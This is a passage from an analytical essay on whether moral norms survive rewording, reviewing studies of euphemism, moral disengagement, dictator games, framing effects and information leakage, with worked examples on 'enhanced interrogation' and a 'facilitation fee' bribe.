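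Responsibility and the example of other people can have large effects even when nobody renames anything. Diener, Beaman and colleagues (1976), in *Effects of Deindividuation Variables on Stealing Among Halloween Trick-or-Treaters*, secretly observed 1,352 children who came to houses in Seattle on Halloween. A woman told each child to take one piece of candy and then left the room, where there was also a bowl of coins. In some houses she first asked the children for their names and addresses. In some she also announced that the smallest child would be responsible if any extra candy went missing. These are the shares of children who took extra candy or money:

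| | All children identified | All children anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.5% | 21.4% |
| In a group | 20.8% | 57.2% |
| In a group, with the smallest child responsible | 10.5% | 80.0% |

Among anonymous groups, making one child responsible raised the share of children who stole from 57.2% to 80%, a shift of about 0.66 on the bell-curve scale. Replacing "take" with "steal" in the money game shifted behaviour by 0.48 on the same scale. The comparison is rough, because the studies differ in almost every respect and the 80% comes from only 80 children. Their decisions were also not independent, since in most groups the other children did the same as the first. Still, an experiment that varies responsibility along with a label has to separate their effects.

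The Halloween results also complicate Bandura's account of responsibility. When the woman knew everybody's name, making one child responsible seems to have reduced stealing, from 20.8% to 10.5%, although the other children now had someone else to blame. This difference could be due to chance, since only 57 children were in that condition. Diener and colleagues suggest that the children didn't want to get a friend into trouble, or that the warning reminded them that taking more was wrong. They also note that their results can't show whether anonymous children had escaped their own consciences or just the risk of punishment.

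Deindividuation is a loss of restraint that supposedly occurs when members of a group no longer see one another as individuals. Diener (1977), in *Deindividuation*, reviewed the research and concluded that it had failed to confirm that deindividuation causes antisocial behaviour. Bandura and colleagues cite this review among their evidence that euphemistic labels and altered responsibility make people more aggressive. Both claims could be true, because a label could increase aggression in some other way. But Diener's conclusion is a good reason not to infer what people are thinking or feeling from their worse behaviour alone.

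### "Just borrowing it"

Since the laboratory studies had not measured moral disengagement, Bandura and colleagues developed a questionnaire for it with 32 excuses, four for each mechanism. They asked 799 schoolchildren aged 10 to 15 in a town near Rome to rate how far they agreed with each excuse on a three-point scale. Each child's moral disengagement score is the sum of these ratings.

In the four euphemism items, slapping and shoving someone is "just a way of joking", hitting obnoxious classmates is just giving them "a lesson", taking a bicycle without permission is just "borrowing it", and it is not a bad thing to "get high" once in a while. The bicycle item is the clearest euphemism. The item about classmates mixes euphemism with victim-blaming, because it calls the classmates obnoxious. The last item doesn't give a milder name to something the child is likely to condemn, and a child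 who agrees with it may have no objection to drugs.

Children with higher scores tended to be more aggressive, according to the children themselves, their classmates and their mothers. A correlation of 0 means that two measures are unrelated, and 1 or −1 that they correspond perfectly. The correlation between score and aggression was 0.52 in elementary school and 0.36 in junior high school when children reported on themselves, 0.46 and 0.29 when classmates reported on them, and 0.38 and 0.29 when mothers did. Among the older children, the score also correlated with delinquency, at 0.45 in the children's own reports and 0.27 in their mothers'. The reports from classmates and mothers matter because children who admit to bad attitudes may also be the ones who admit to bad behaviour.

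The link with guilt was much weaker. Older children who scored higher expected to feel less guilt and less need to make amends, but the correlation was only −0.18, so the score accounts for about 3% of the differences in expected guilt. According to the theory, disengagement works by preventing self-reproach, so one would expect a closer connection. In Bandura and colleagues' statistical model, disengagement was related to delinquency partly directly and partly through less guilt, less helpfulness and more anger. They warn that the causal reading needs caution because the data come from a single period. For example, a boy who has already taken several bicycles has a motive to think of it as borrowing, in which case the excuse would result from the theft.

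It is also hard to tell how much euphemism contributed to these correlations. Bandura and colleagues report results for four groups of mechanisms, not for each mechanism. The group that recasts the act, which combines euphemism with moral justification and advantageous comparison, correlated at 0.42 with delinquency and 0.34 with aggression. The correlations were nearly as high for blaming and dehumanising victims, at 0.39 and 0.33, but only 0.19 and 0.16 for avoiding responsibility. One of the euphemism items asks about getting high, and the delinquency measure includes drug use, so a child who takes drugs and sees nothing wrong with it would raise the 0.42 correlation without disengaging from any norm.

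The children's answers reflected a single factor rather than separate clusters for the eight mechanisms, but that factor explained only 16.2% of the variation. The questionnaire has a reliability of 0.82, which for 32 items implies an average correlation between items of only about 0.12. The total score is fairly dependable because it adds up so many answers, but whether a child accepts "borrowing" only weakly predicts whether he accepts any other particular excuse.

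The children used euphemisms and advantageous comparisons less than most of the other mechanisms. Bandura and colleagues think this is because both require considerable mental skill, but agreeing with a ready-made excuse doesn't require much. A simpler explanation is that most children can see that taking a bicycle without permission isn't borrowing it.

Pelton and colleagues (2004) also found a single factor and broadly similar results in a study of African American single-parent families, according to the lecture notes *Moral Disengagement: The Evidence*. The notes conclude that moral disengagement occurs and can explain some moral judgments and actions. The questionnaire does seem to identify children who excuse bad behaviour and engage in it. But each child saw each excuse in only one wording, so the results can't show that a child who accepts "borrowing" would have condemned the same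 act if it were called "stealing".

### A norm switched off, or a different norm?

Suppose a girl agrees with the questionnaire statement that it is all right to fight to protect her friends. On Bandura's theory, she has a norm against violence and has disengaged it. But she may just believe that violence is wrong except in defence of other people, as many thoughtful adults do.

In *Moral Disengagement as a Psychological Construct*, a review of Bandura's 2015 book on the subject, Dahl and Waltzer (2018) object that moral principles often conflict, and that people who break one are frequently trying to respect another. Edward Snowden broke promises and the law when he leaked secret documents about American surveillance, but he could appeal to privacy and the prevention of abuse. Someone can think he was right and still care about promises.

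Dahl and Waltzer's best evidence is that people allow exceptions to moral norms even when they have nothing to excuse. Children and adults will say that a man may steal a drug to save his wife's life, or that a bystander may sacrifice one person to save five. These cases are hypothetical, so the people judging them have no guilt to escape. In research by Dahl and his colleagues, many participants remained torn about sacrificing one person for five even when they decided it was permissible. Dahl and Waltzer argue that these participants should not have felt torn if they had switched off their norm against killing.

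Dahl and Waltzer also object that researchers have to make a moral judgment themselves before they can call anyone disengaged. In one study of support for military force, Bandura and others counted it as disengagement to say that force is justified when it prevents more suffering than it causes. But a person can say that about the Allied landings in Normandy, Dahl and Waltzer point out, without risking any self-respect. They write that such cases could equally well be called "moral misengagement", meaning that people apply moral considerations wrongly.

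This affects how we should interpret some otherwise impressive results. *Moral Disengagement: The Evidence* reports that, in the same study, Americans scored higher on moral disengagement after the attacks of September 11, and that this accounted for the rise in support for military force. An attack on one's country is a reason to think that force is sometimes justified. If the questionnaire measures whether people think so, we should expect their answers to predict support for using force.

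The objection is strongest for the items on moral justification, because they usually include the competing principle. For example, the item that it is all right to lie to keep friends out of trouble appeals to loyalty. In contrast, a child who thinks that taking a bicycle is "just borrowing it" is denying that the act is theft, without giving any principle that would justify theft.

Dahl and Waltzer have a different explanation that could cover such cases. They interviewed college students about cheating. Nearly all the students said that cheating is generally wrong, and all of them remembered doing it at least once. About half said they hadn't thought it was wrong at the time, and many were unsure what counted as academic misconduct. Those who had known it was wrong often mentioned a lack of time, a need to do well or a wish to help a fellow student. Dahl and Waltzer infer that the students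 were uncertain about the facts or were balancing several concerns, and had not disengaged their norm against cheating.

But Bandura could use the same interviews as evidence for his own theory. A student who condemns cheating and then finds the rules unclear just when she wants to copy a paragraph may be genuinely confused, or she may have found a way to avoid guilt. Her memory can't settle this, since she would probably remember being confused in both cases. Dahl and Waltzer themselves say that these retrospective reports need corroboration.

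In his reply to the review, Bandura argues that theories of moral reasoning are incomplete. Researchers rarely measured behaviour, he says, so nobody knows how closely people's moral reasoning corresponds to what they do. He is right that judgments about imaginary thefts can't show how people live with real ones. But this doesn't answer the objection that people who steal may have acted on a different principle. The questionnaire also measures what children think of an excuse, not whether they used it before doing something wrong.

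The weak link with guilt doesn't settle the dispute either, because both theories predict the same correlations. A child who sees nothing wrong with fighting would accept excuses for it, feel little guilt and fight more often, and so would a child who condemns fighting but is good at finding excuses.

*Situationally Selective Activation of Moral Disengagement Mechanisms in School Bullying* compared the same pupils' responses to bullying when the victim was mean, when the victim was likeable, when there was a group to conform to, and when an audience laughed. Pupils offered moral justifications much more readily when the victim was mean than in the other three situations, with within-person effects between 0.70 and 0.74. So agreeing with an excuse doesn't simply reflect a fixed attitude to bullying. But a mean victim may have provoked the bully, and a pupil could consistently believe that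 hurting people is wrong unless the victim started it.

Euphemisms followed a different pattern. Pupils used them slightly more when an audience laughed or the victim was likeable than in the other two situations. A laughing audience makes it easier to describe bullying as a joke. The result for likeable victims is harder to explain, because no obvious moral principle makes it more acceptable to bully somebody nice. Perhaps pupils who can't blame the victim use milder words instead, as Bandura would expect. But the effects for the likeable victim were only 0.10 and 0.11, much too small to support a general theory.

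### Choosing a name for one's own selfish option

A person who steals a bicycle and calls it borrowing may have been willing to take it because of that word, or she may have decided to take it first and looked for a suitable word afterward. Experimenters can begin to separate these possibilities by letting people choose the label.

In the third study of *Playing with words*, by Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales, 177 people took part as dictators or receivers in a game where the dictator either keeps 50 cents or gives it to the receiver, a stranger. Each participant, in either role, chose between two descriptions of the dictator's options. In one, the dictator steals or does not steal the money from the other person. In the second, the dictator boosts or does not boost the other person with the money.

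Half of the receivers chose "steal", but only 30.5% of the dictators did. The receivers had a financial reason to prefer "steal", since other dictators had given the money away much more often under that name. The dictators had no such reason, because the payoffs were the same and nobody could stop them from keeping the money, but most still preferred not to have their own selfish option called "steal".

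Capraro and colleagues suggest that selfish dictators may choose words that make keeping the money easier to justify. But a dictator might also choose "boost" because "steal" seems inaccurate in a game that allows her to keep the money. A generous dictator might choose it because "boosting" a stranger sounds more pleasant than not stealing from him.

Of the dictators who chose "boost", 12% then gave the money away, compared with 23% of those who chose "steal". This is what we would expect if selfish people prefer the milder name, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.158). The connection was also weak. About 72% of the dictators who kept the money had chosen "boost", but so had about 54% of those who gave it away. If half the participants were dictators, only around 14 people gave the money away, so the 54% figure is very uncertain.

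The percentages also imply that roughly 23% of all dictators chose to call the selfish option stealing and then took it. Some of them may not have read carefully. But if people needed a mild description to act selfishly, we would expect those who could choose between two descriptions to avoid the harsh one. Perhaps these dictators had no objection to stealing 50 cents in a game, or saw that it wasn't really stealing.

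When Capraro and Vanzo assigned the verbs at random in their earlier experiment, "steal" led to 24.5 points more giving than "boost". The participants had not chosen the word, so their motives can't explain that difference. When dictators chose the word themselves, the difference was only 11 points. If selfish people had tended to choose "boost", the difference should have been larger than in the earlier experiment, because their selfishness would have added to the effect of the word. Maybe a word has less effect on people who know they chose it. But with so few dictators, the margin of error is about 18 points, so the true difference could be as large as in the earlier experiment.

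The receivers' choices show that some people understand how wording can change what others do. In the first study, 332 receivers chose among all six verbs from the earlier experiment. They chose "steal" significantly more often than the one time in six expected by chance, and "boost" and "demand" less often than that. In the second study, 162 receivers chose between "steal" and "boost" and then predicted what the dictator would do. Half of those who chose "steal" expected to get the money, compared with a quarter of those who chose "boost". Receivers overestimated dictators' generosity, but the 25-point gap between the two groups almost exactly matches the difference the verbs had made to dictators' behavior. Some receivers may have adjusted their predictions to justify the verb they had just chosen.

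Receivers who did better on a short test of careful thinking were more likely to choose "steal" over "boost", both in the first study and in the second and third combined. In the first study, though, the scores did not clearly predict who would choose "steal" over the other five verbs taken together. Capraro and colleagues estimate from the difference between receivers and dictators that only about 20% of people choose the wording strategically. They note that this figure combines receivers who want to influence a dictator with dictators who want to justify themselves, and that these may be different people.

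A strong correlation between mild words and selfish acts wouldn't show that the words caused the acts. Suppose that 70 of 100 people would keep the money under either name, 5 would give it away under either name, and 25 would keep it only under "boost". These numbers roughly fit the experiment with assigned verbs, provided nobody would keep the money only under "steal". Now suppose that people pick their own word, and the 70 choose "boost" while the other 30 choose "steal". Everyone who uses the milder word then keeps the money, and everyone who uses the harsher word gives it away. All 70 would have kept the money under "steal" too, though an observer might conclude that the milder word had a very large effect.

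Suppose instead that all 100 choose "boost". Then 95 keep the money, and 25 of them do so because of the word. This time the observer can't find any connection between words and behaviour, because everybody used the same word. Merely watching how people describe their own conduct can therefore make wording look more or less important than it is.

To measure the effect of choosing, an experimenter would have to randomly assign dictators either to pick a name or to use "steal", then compare how much money each group kept. Capraro and colleagues had no group with an imposed name. Their study and the earlier one are at least compatible with both causes operating together. A motive would lead a person to the milder word, and for some people the word would then remove the last obstacle to keeping the money. That would be close to what Bandura describes, although nobody asked these dictators whether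 they felt any guilt.

### An official name for a killing

Governments also choose names for their own acts. After American forces killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011, President Obama described the killing as "justice", which *Effects of Labeling and Group Category of Evaluators on Evaluations of Aggression* gives as an example of labelling. The word counts as a euphemism because it is more agreeable than "killing". Calling the killing justice also asserts that bin Laden deserved to die, which makes the label a moral justification as well.

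Obama announced the killing after it had happened, so the announcement can't have made anyone willing to carry it out. We also can't tell from it how he and the soldiers had described the operation to themselves beforehand. It may have made the public more approving, but no comparable public heard the news without the word, and many Americans would surely have approved of bin Laden's death whatever the president called it. The word also doesn't show that Obama had silenced a norm against killing, because he may have believed, as many of his listeners did, that this killing was just.

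## Whether the two wordings mean the same

Someone who approved of "justice" for bin Laden but would have objected to a killing can say that the word "justice" added a claim, that he deserved to die, and that she was responding to it. People could defend many of their answers in framing experiments this way. The defence challenges the second premise of the argument against stable norms, which is that the rewordings kept the meaning. Sometimes the two wordings assert different things, and sometimes they assert the same thing but a listener can learn something from the speaker's choice of words.

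### Words that assert different things

Capraro and Vanzo used SentiWordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, to help choose the verbs for their money game. It defines "steal" as taking something without the owner's consent, and the relevant sense of "take" as taking something into one's possession. So unlike "take", "steal" implies that the 50 cents belonged to someone who hadn't agreed to lose it. A participant who believed this had an extra reason to leave the money alone, so a stable norm against theft could explain why more people gave the money away when the verb was "steal".

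But participants may not have taken the verbs very literally. The database defines "demand" as requesting something urgently and forcefully, and "donate" as giving to a charity or good cause. A dictator who kept the money didn't request anything, though, and the stranger wasn't a charity. An experimenter could test the ownership explanation by telling participants that the money belongs to nobody until the dictator decides. If "steal" still made people more generous, beliefs about ownership would be an unlikely cause.

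In the disease problem, the dispute is about whether people read the numbers as exact. The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", much as someone who says she has $20 for a taxi may have $30, and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". On this reading, the two sure options don't mean the same thing.

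Suppose a reader treats every number that fits the sentence as equally likely. If at least 200 of the 600 people survive, she expects 400 survivors on average. If at least 400 die, she expects 100. The gamble saves 200 on average under either description. So if she follows the same rule in both cases, to save as many people as possible, she should choose the sure option when she reads about lives saved and the gamble when she reads about deaths, which is the pattern Tversky and Kahneman found.

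In one of Mandel's experiments, most participants said they had understood the number as "at least", and only these participants showed the usual framing effect. But the groups were based on participants' own readings of the sentence, so they may have differed in other ways. In another experiment, Mandel added the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the sure option when it was described in lives saved and 26% when it was described in deaths. With "exactly", 59% and 43% did. The gap fell by half, but with only about 38 people in each group, the reduction could easily be due to chance (p = 0.293).

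Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and reported the results in *Exactly* (2013), a post on their research blog. They found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly" (p < 0.001). Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a classroom version for years. Among 250 of his students, 63% chose to save 200 people for certain, but only 25% chose to let 400 die for certain. On the bell-curve scale, this shift is about 1.0, larger than the published average for the problem. Mandel's reading may explain some people's choices but is probably not the main cause of the effect. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues add in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (2025) that similar effects occur with gambles for money, where it is hard to believe that people read a sure gain as a minimum.

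They also mention an experiment by Anton Kühberger (1995) in which the effect disappeared when the sure option stated both halves of the outcome, for example that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not. This seems to support the idea that missing information causes the effect. But a sentence with both halves sounds neither purely good nor purely bad, so readers may no longer think in terms of gains or losses, and prospect theory could explain the result equally well. Adding "exactly" is a better test because it makes the number precise without changing the tone.

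Bart Geurts (2011) proposes a stricter test, under which two sentences mean the same only if swapping one for the other inside a longer sentence doesn't change the longer sentence's meaning. Someone who puts "it's good that" in front of the sure options in the disease problem approves of 200 survivals in one case and of 400 deaths in the other, so the two longer sentences plainly don't mean the same. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that this matters if the shorter sentences give a listener the same information. The test is also too strict. Whenever people evaluate an outcome differently under two descriptions, one could add "it's good that" to each and conclude that the descriptions differ in meaning. No framing effect could then count as a response to wording alone, and the claim that norms survive rewording would be true by definition.

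### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

Speakers don't choose at random between two sentences that assert the same thing. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, therefore introduce information equivalence, a stricter standard than logical equivalence. Two descriptions meet it only if a listener can't infer anything relevant to her choice from which one the speaker used. If she can, the speaker has "leaked" information, and the listener may have good reason to choose differently.

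McKenzie and colleagues review the evidence that listeners pick up leaked information. In one experiment, participants sat in front of a full cup of water and an empty one. They were asked to pour water from one into the other and then place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" at the edge of the table. Although the two cups then held the same amount, those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full. Speakers are likewise more likely to call a cup half empty if it used to be full.

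A speaker's choice of wording can also reveal his opinion. Duchon and colleagues (1989) found that people playing the part of a supervisor gave a research team more money after reading that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than after reading that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie later gave people a description of either an impressive team or a poor one and asked them to report its record to a manager. They were more likely to mention successes when the team was impressive. A manager who hears that 30 of 50 projects succeeded can work out that 20 failed, but she also learns that the speaker probably thinks well of the team.

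Leong and colleagues (2017) tested whether such inferences produce framing effects. Their participants read that a basketball player had either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots", and those who read "made" considered him more valuable. A second group estimated how typical players perform, and tended to give a lower figure after reading "made". A third group read both descriptions of the player, along with an estimate from someone in the second group. They still valued him more if that estimate came from someone who had read "made", so the inference was enough to reproduce the effect without a one-sided description.

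In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect, presumably because they already knew what was typical. They were as susceptible as everyone else to the framing of a medical treatment, so careful reading doesn't explain the smaller effect.

More recent work links framing effects to skill in inferring what a sentence implies. The sentence "girls are just as good as boys at math" suggests that boys set the standard. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 597 Americans read a report containing such sentences, with either girls or boys as the standard. They then asked which sex was naturally better at maths, and which part of the report had most influenced the answer. Among the 29% who didn't mention the comparisons, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard, compared with 35% when girls were. Among those who did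 mention them, the figures were 51% and 29%.

Participants also took a test of how well they could infer a journalist's beliefs from sentences of this kind. Those who chose the group the report had used as the standard averaged 80% correct, and those who chose the other group averaged 70%. The difference is modest, so skilful inference seems to be only part of the explanation. A second experiment included groups without a relevant stereotype, such as people from Montana and Wyoming. Here, participants who mentioned the comparisons no longer showed a weaker effect than the others. Holmes and colleagues conclude that people can notice what a sentence implies and then reject it, for instance because it expresses a stereotype they dislike. A listener could presumably treat "enhanced interrogation" the same way.

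If every hint counts as a difference in meaning, hardly any rewording is a paraphrase. McKenzie and colleagues point out that speakers can leak information even by choosing the passive over the active voice, or "half a dozen" over "six". Philosophers of language usually assign such hints to pragmatics, which covers what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. Fisher's *Meaning and framing* (2020) examines whether hints about what is normal might instead be part of literal meaning.

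Whether the hints belong to the meaning makes little difference to the argument about norms. If they do, the rewording changed the meaning, and the second premise is false. If they don't, the second premise can still be true, but the fourth is doubtful. It says that when a person's judgment changes under a faithful rewording, her norm depends on form. But if her judgment changed because she learned something about the act from the hints, the change doesn't show that her norm depends on form.

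### A fixed norm that gives two verdicts

Suppose a listener hears that guards have interrogated a prisoner, and she thinks mild and severe treatment are equally likely. She knows that speakers call mild treatment "enhanced interrogation" 80% of the time and severe treatment 30% of the time, and that they otherwise say "torture". Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the probability that the treatment was mild:

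P(mild | "enhanced interrogation") = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%

P(mild | "torture") = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.10 / 0.45 ≈ 22%

If her rule is to condemn the guards whenever severe treatment is more likely than not, she condemns them after hearing "torture" but not after hearing "enhanced interrogation". Her norm is the same in both cases, and she has reasoned correctly. Now suppose that, on a seven-point scale of wrongness, she rates mild treatment 4 and severe treatment 7, and weights the two ratings by their probabilities. Her rating is 4.8 after hearing "enhanced interrogation" and 6.3 after hearing "torture". An experimenter who saw only the ratings might conclude that her norm depends on wording.

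The label matters less the more she already knows. "Enhanced interrogation" multiplies the odds of severe treatment by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and "torture" multiplies them by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. If other evidence has already persuaded her that the treatment was severe, neither label can change her belief much:

| Belief in severe treatment before the label | After "enhanced interrogation" | After "torture" | Gap in wrongness ratings |
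|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 78% | 1.52 |
| 80% | 60% | 93% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 77% | 97% | 0.59 |
| 95% | 88% | 99% | 0.32 |
| 99% | 97% | 99.7% | 0.07 |

Who is speaking also matters. If a government spokesman says "enhanced interrogation" whether the guards' treatment was mild or severe, the listener should ignore the phrase when judging how severe it was. The French study of corporate euphemisms is some evidence against the leakage explanation, because people who distrusted companies were mostly swayed as much as everyone else. But the euphemisms appeared in the researchers' description of the case, so distrustful participants may not have thought of them as a company's own words.

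### When the listener already knows what happened

The example suggests a test. If a euphemism works only by conveying information about the act, it should not affect someone who has a full description of the act and believes it. In the experiments on euphemism, the effect shrank when participants received the facts or translated the label into plain terms, but it didn't disappear, so something else must explain the rest.

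Participants may not have fully believed the description. Half of the original gap would remain if the listener in the example were only about 86% sure of severe treatment before hearing the label. That is a lot of doubt about the stated facts of an invented story, although it might be normal for a news report. A fifth of the gap would remain if she were 95% sure. So doubt can easily explain a small remaining effect, but not a large one.

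The description may also have been less complete than it seemed. In the basketball experiment, a reader could know both percentages and still not know how good a typical player was. Someone who knows exactly what an interrogator did may likewise infer from "enhanced interrogation" that a lawyer had approved it, or that the prisoner was dangerous. An experimenter would have to find out what people infer from the label and state it openly before calling the description complete.

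Even a complete description of the act doesn't show what the speaker thinks of it. A speaker who says "torture" probably disapproves. If the listener respects his judgment, she may take his disapproval as a sign that she has underestimated how bad the act was, without adopting a new rule about what is wrong. Or she may change her answer out of politeness without changing her opinion.

An experimenter could tell participants that a computer had picked the label at random. They could then infer nothing from the label about what the guards had done or what the speaker thought of it. Ordinary experiments also assign wordings at random, but participants usually don't know this, so they can reasonably treat the wording as somebody's choice. If participants believed that the choice was random and the label still had an effect, the most likely explanation would be the feelings that the word arouses.

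Showing the same person every label should have a similar result, because no speaker then seems to prefer one of them. In Capraro and Vanzo's second study, participants saw every label and "steal" still affected their moral ratings, which makes leakage a less likely explanation there.

### Whether people have to answer consistently

According to the leakage explanation, people can reasonably respond differently to two wordings because the wordings give them different information. McKenzie and colleagues offer a second defence, which applies even when the information is the same. They argue that description invariance assumes a rational person always has a complete ranking of her options, and that people's values are often too vague to provide one.

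For example, suppose someone thinks that one point of a first quality is worth between two and three points of a second, and has no more exact view. Option A scores 5 on both qualities. Option B scores 4 on the first and 7.5 on the second. A's one-point lead on the first quality is worth two to three points of the second, and A trails by 2.5 points there, so her values don't determine which option is better. She isn't indifferent either, because raising B's second score to 7.6 wouldn't settle the matter. If she picks A under one description and B under another, neither choice is worse by her values.

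Values can also conflict. McKenzie and colleagues mention Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. In the disease problem, a person might want both to guarantee that some people survive and to keep a chance that everyone does. The description could determine which aim she thinks of first. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent choices, though harmless one at a time, can be harmful in combination. Kahneman and Tversky constructed a pair of problems in which the usual answers together left people slightly worse off than the opposite answers would have.

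The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing that it can be rational to value an outcome differently under two descriptions even when you know they describe the same outcome. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who can sail to Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

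Bermúdez starts from the idea that rational preferences rest on reasons. Different descriptions draw attention to different reasons, and a person with a complicated decision ought to consider all of them. If no single description captures everything that matters, she may reason well and still end up with preferences like Agamemnon's. He doesn't extend this defence to the standard laboratory effects. In those experiments, he says, people typically fail to notice that the descriptions are equivalent, and revise their preferences when someone points it out.

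Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, replies that preferences like Agamemnon's hold only other things being equal. His preferences for obeying the goddess and for not killing his child are therefore compatible, since neither is a final ranking of what he could do. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, object that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. For example, someone can like a car's speed and hate its price without having two opinions about whether to buy it.

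This seems the better account of Agamemnon's dilemma. His duties to the goddess and to his daughter may both be stable, but he hasn't decided which matters more. Lau also suggests that one can accept rational framing effects and keep description invariance by treating the description as part of what a person chooses. That makes the principle much weaker, because if "following Artemis's will" and "murdering Iphigenia" count as different objects of choice, it no longer requires Agamemnon to treat them alike.

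Żuradzki (2022), by contrast, argues in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons* that Bermúdez is too cautious and that rational framing effects may occur even in many of the standard experiments. Bermúdez answers his critics in *Frames and rationality* (2022).

Neither Bermúdez nor Żuradzki shows that norms survive every rewording. Suppose Agamemnon approves of the sacrifice when a priest calls it Artemis's will and condemns it when his wife calls it murder, though he knows all the facts both times. His verdict has changed with the wording. If Bermúdez is right, this change can be rational, but it still violates description invariance.

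Kahneman eventually proposed letting the decision maker consider both versions of a problem and judge whether the two differ enough to justify different choices. He and Tversky reported that people wanted to be consistent, but McKenzie and colleagues say the two men never published data on this. Deborah Frisch (1993) asked people who had given different answers to the two versions of the disease problem whether they should have treated both the same. In one experiment 69% said yes, and in another 47% did.

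In one of their new experiments, McKenzie and colleagues found that just over half of participants thought a patient would do well to be influenced by whether her doctor said that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. The participants had seen a pie chart of the results, so they knew the two statements were equivalent. Apparently many people understand that a doctor's wording can be informative.

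In another experiment, participants answered both versions of the disease problem. Of these participants, 71% chose the sure option when it was described in terms of lives saved, and 55% chose it when it was described in terms of deaths. About 20% individually showed the framing effect. If this means that they switched in the usual direction, about 4% must have switched in the other direction, since the two percentages differ by 16 points. In that case, roughly a quarter of participants changed their answer, which is near the bottom of the range from 16% to 74% that the two percentages alone allow.

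The researchers then showed participants the two versions side by side and explained that only the wording differed. On a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), participants who had shown the framing effect rated answering the two versions differently 1.3 on average, and the others rated it 0.1. Arguments for and against consistency made almost no difference. Participants may have defended inconsistency because they had just been inconsistent. The results also come only from the 53% who passed a comprehension question, so they may not represent less careful readers. But they suggest that some people don't think they have to give both descriptions the same answer, even after learning that the two are equivalent.

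### Rewordings that still count against description invariance

McDonald and colleagues answer the leakage objection by arguing that the effects of truly equivalent descriptions would still show moral judgments to be unreliable. That is correct, but their meta-analysis required equal expected outcomes, which don't guarantee equal information. Their average effect may therefore partly reflect people responding sensibly to a hint. The risk is greatest for one-sided percentages, such as survival and mortality rates, because experiments have shown that speakers leak information through them and that listeners use it.

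The disease problem is a better counterexample to description invariance, at least in the version with "exactly". McKenzie and colleagues, who defend the leakage explanation elsewhere, concede that researchers haven't established it for choices of this kind. A speaker who mentions a team's successes may be recommending the team, but in the disease problem the speaker describes both programmes by lives saved or both by deaths, so it is hard to see how he could be recommending one of them. The second defence still applies, though, because people whose values don't rank the two programmes can violate description invariance without violating any norm.

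The leakage objection doesn't apply to translation either. When an experimenter assigns bilinguals to read about the footbridge in Spanish or English, they learn nothing from the language about the man on the bridge or what anyone thinks of pushing him. But the average effect is very small. "Forbid" and "not allow" also mean nearly the same thing, but if Holleman is right, the choice between them mostly affects how people report an attitude.

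Among the euphemisms, "soft commission" is one of the better counterexamples because the rest of the description left participants little to guess about the act, although they could still have inferred that such payments were customary. For "torture" and "enhanced interrogation", only the effect that remains after a full description can count. Before attributing that effect to the word alone, researchers would have to rule out doubt and deference to the speaker.

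## Whether the norm was held throughout

If a person judges an act differently under two wordings that mean the same, we can conclude that her norm depends on wording only when we know she held the norm both times. A man who accepts a payment under one name but would refuse it under another may have had a norm against bribery all along, or he may never have had one that covers such payments. His behaviour under one name doesn't show which is true, so it helps to work out what we would expect to see in each case.

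### Four explanations for one payment

An official imports medical equipment for his ministry. He says bribery is wrong, and he once reported a colleague for it. One shipment lacks a required certificate, and his agent tells him the customs officer will release it anyway for a "facilitation fee" of €200, which the officer will keep. The official pays. If the agent had called the payment a bribe, the official would have refused.

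In some countries the law does not treat a payment as bribery if it only speeds up a decision whose outcome is already certain. That exemption wouldn't help here, because without the certificate the shipment should stay where it is. The official knows all this, so the milder name hides no facts from him. There are at least four ways to explain what he did:

- **He never had a norm against payments like this one.** His rule covers buying contracts and court verdicts, but not small sums to junior officers. He would have refused a "bribe" only because the word would have made him suspect something more serious.
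- **He has the norm but didn't classify the payment as a bribe.** He thinks of fees as belonging with stamps and forms, and if someone had asked him, he would have denied that this was bribery.
- **He knew it was a bribe, and another motive won.** A hospital was waiting for the equipment, and the milder name reduced the guilt he expected to feel, as Bandura's theory of self-sanctions would predict.
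- **His norm operates only when something in the situation activates it.** He would have agreed at once that the fee was a bribe, but nobody asked, and it didn't occur to him to apply the rule.

Now suppose somebody shows him both descriptions together and points out that they refer to the same payment.

| Explanation | What he does when he sees both descriptions | Universal version | Recognition version |
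|---|---|---|---|
| No norm against such payments | Accepts the payment under both names | Survives | Survives |
| Didn't classify it as a bribe | Refuses under both names | Refuted | Survives |
| Another motive won | Calls it wrong under both names, but may still pay | Refuted for conduct, if the name tipped the balance | Refuted for conduct, if the name tipped the balance |
| Norm not activated | Refuses under both names, because "bribe" activates the norm | Refuted | Survives |

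The table is based on the assumption that keeping a norm means judging and acting by it. If endorsing the norm is enough to keep it, the official kept his in every case where he had one, and nothing he did with the customs officer could refute any version of the claim.

No single payment can refute the majority version, because it allows exceptions. But people who arrange bribes presumably avoid the word and offer a commission, a gift or something for the official's trouble. If so, most of the names the official hears may be mild, and his norm could fail under most of them even if it holds under every paraphrase a philosopher would think of first.

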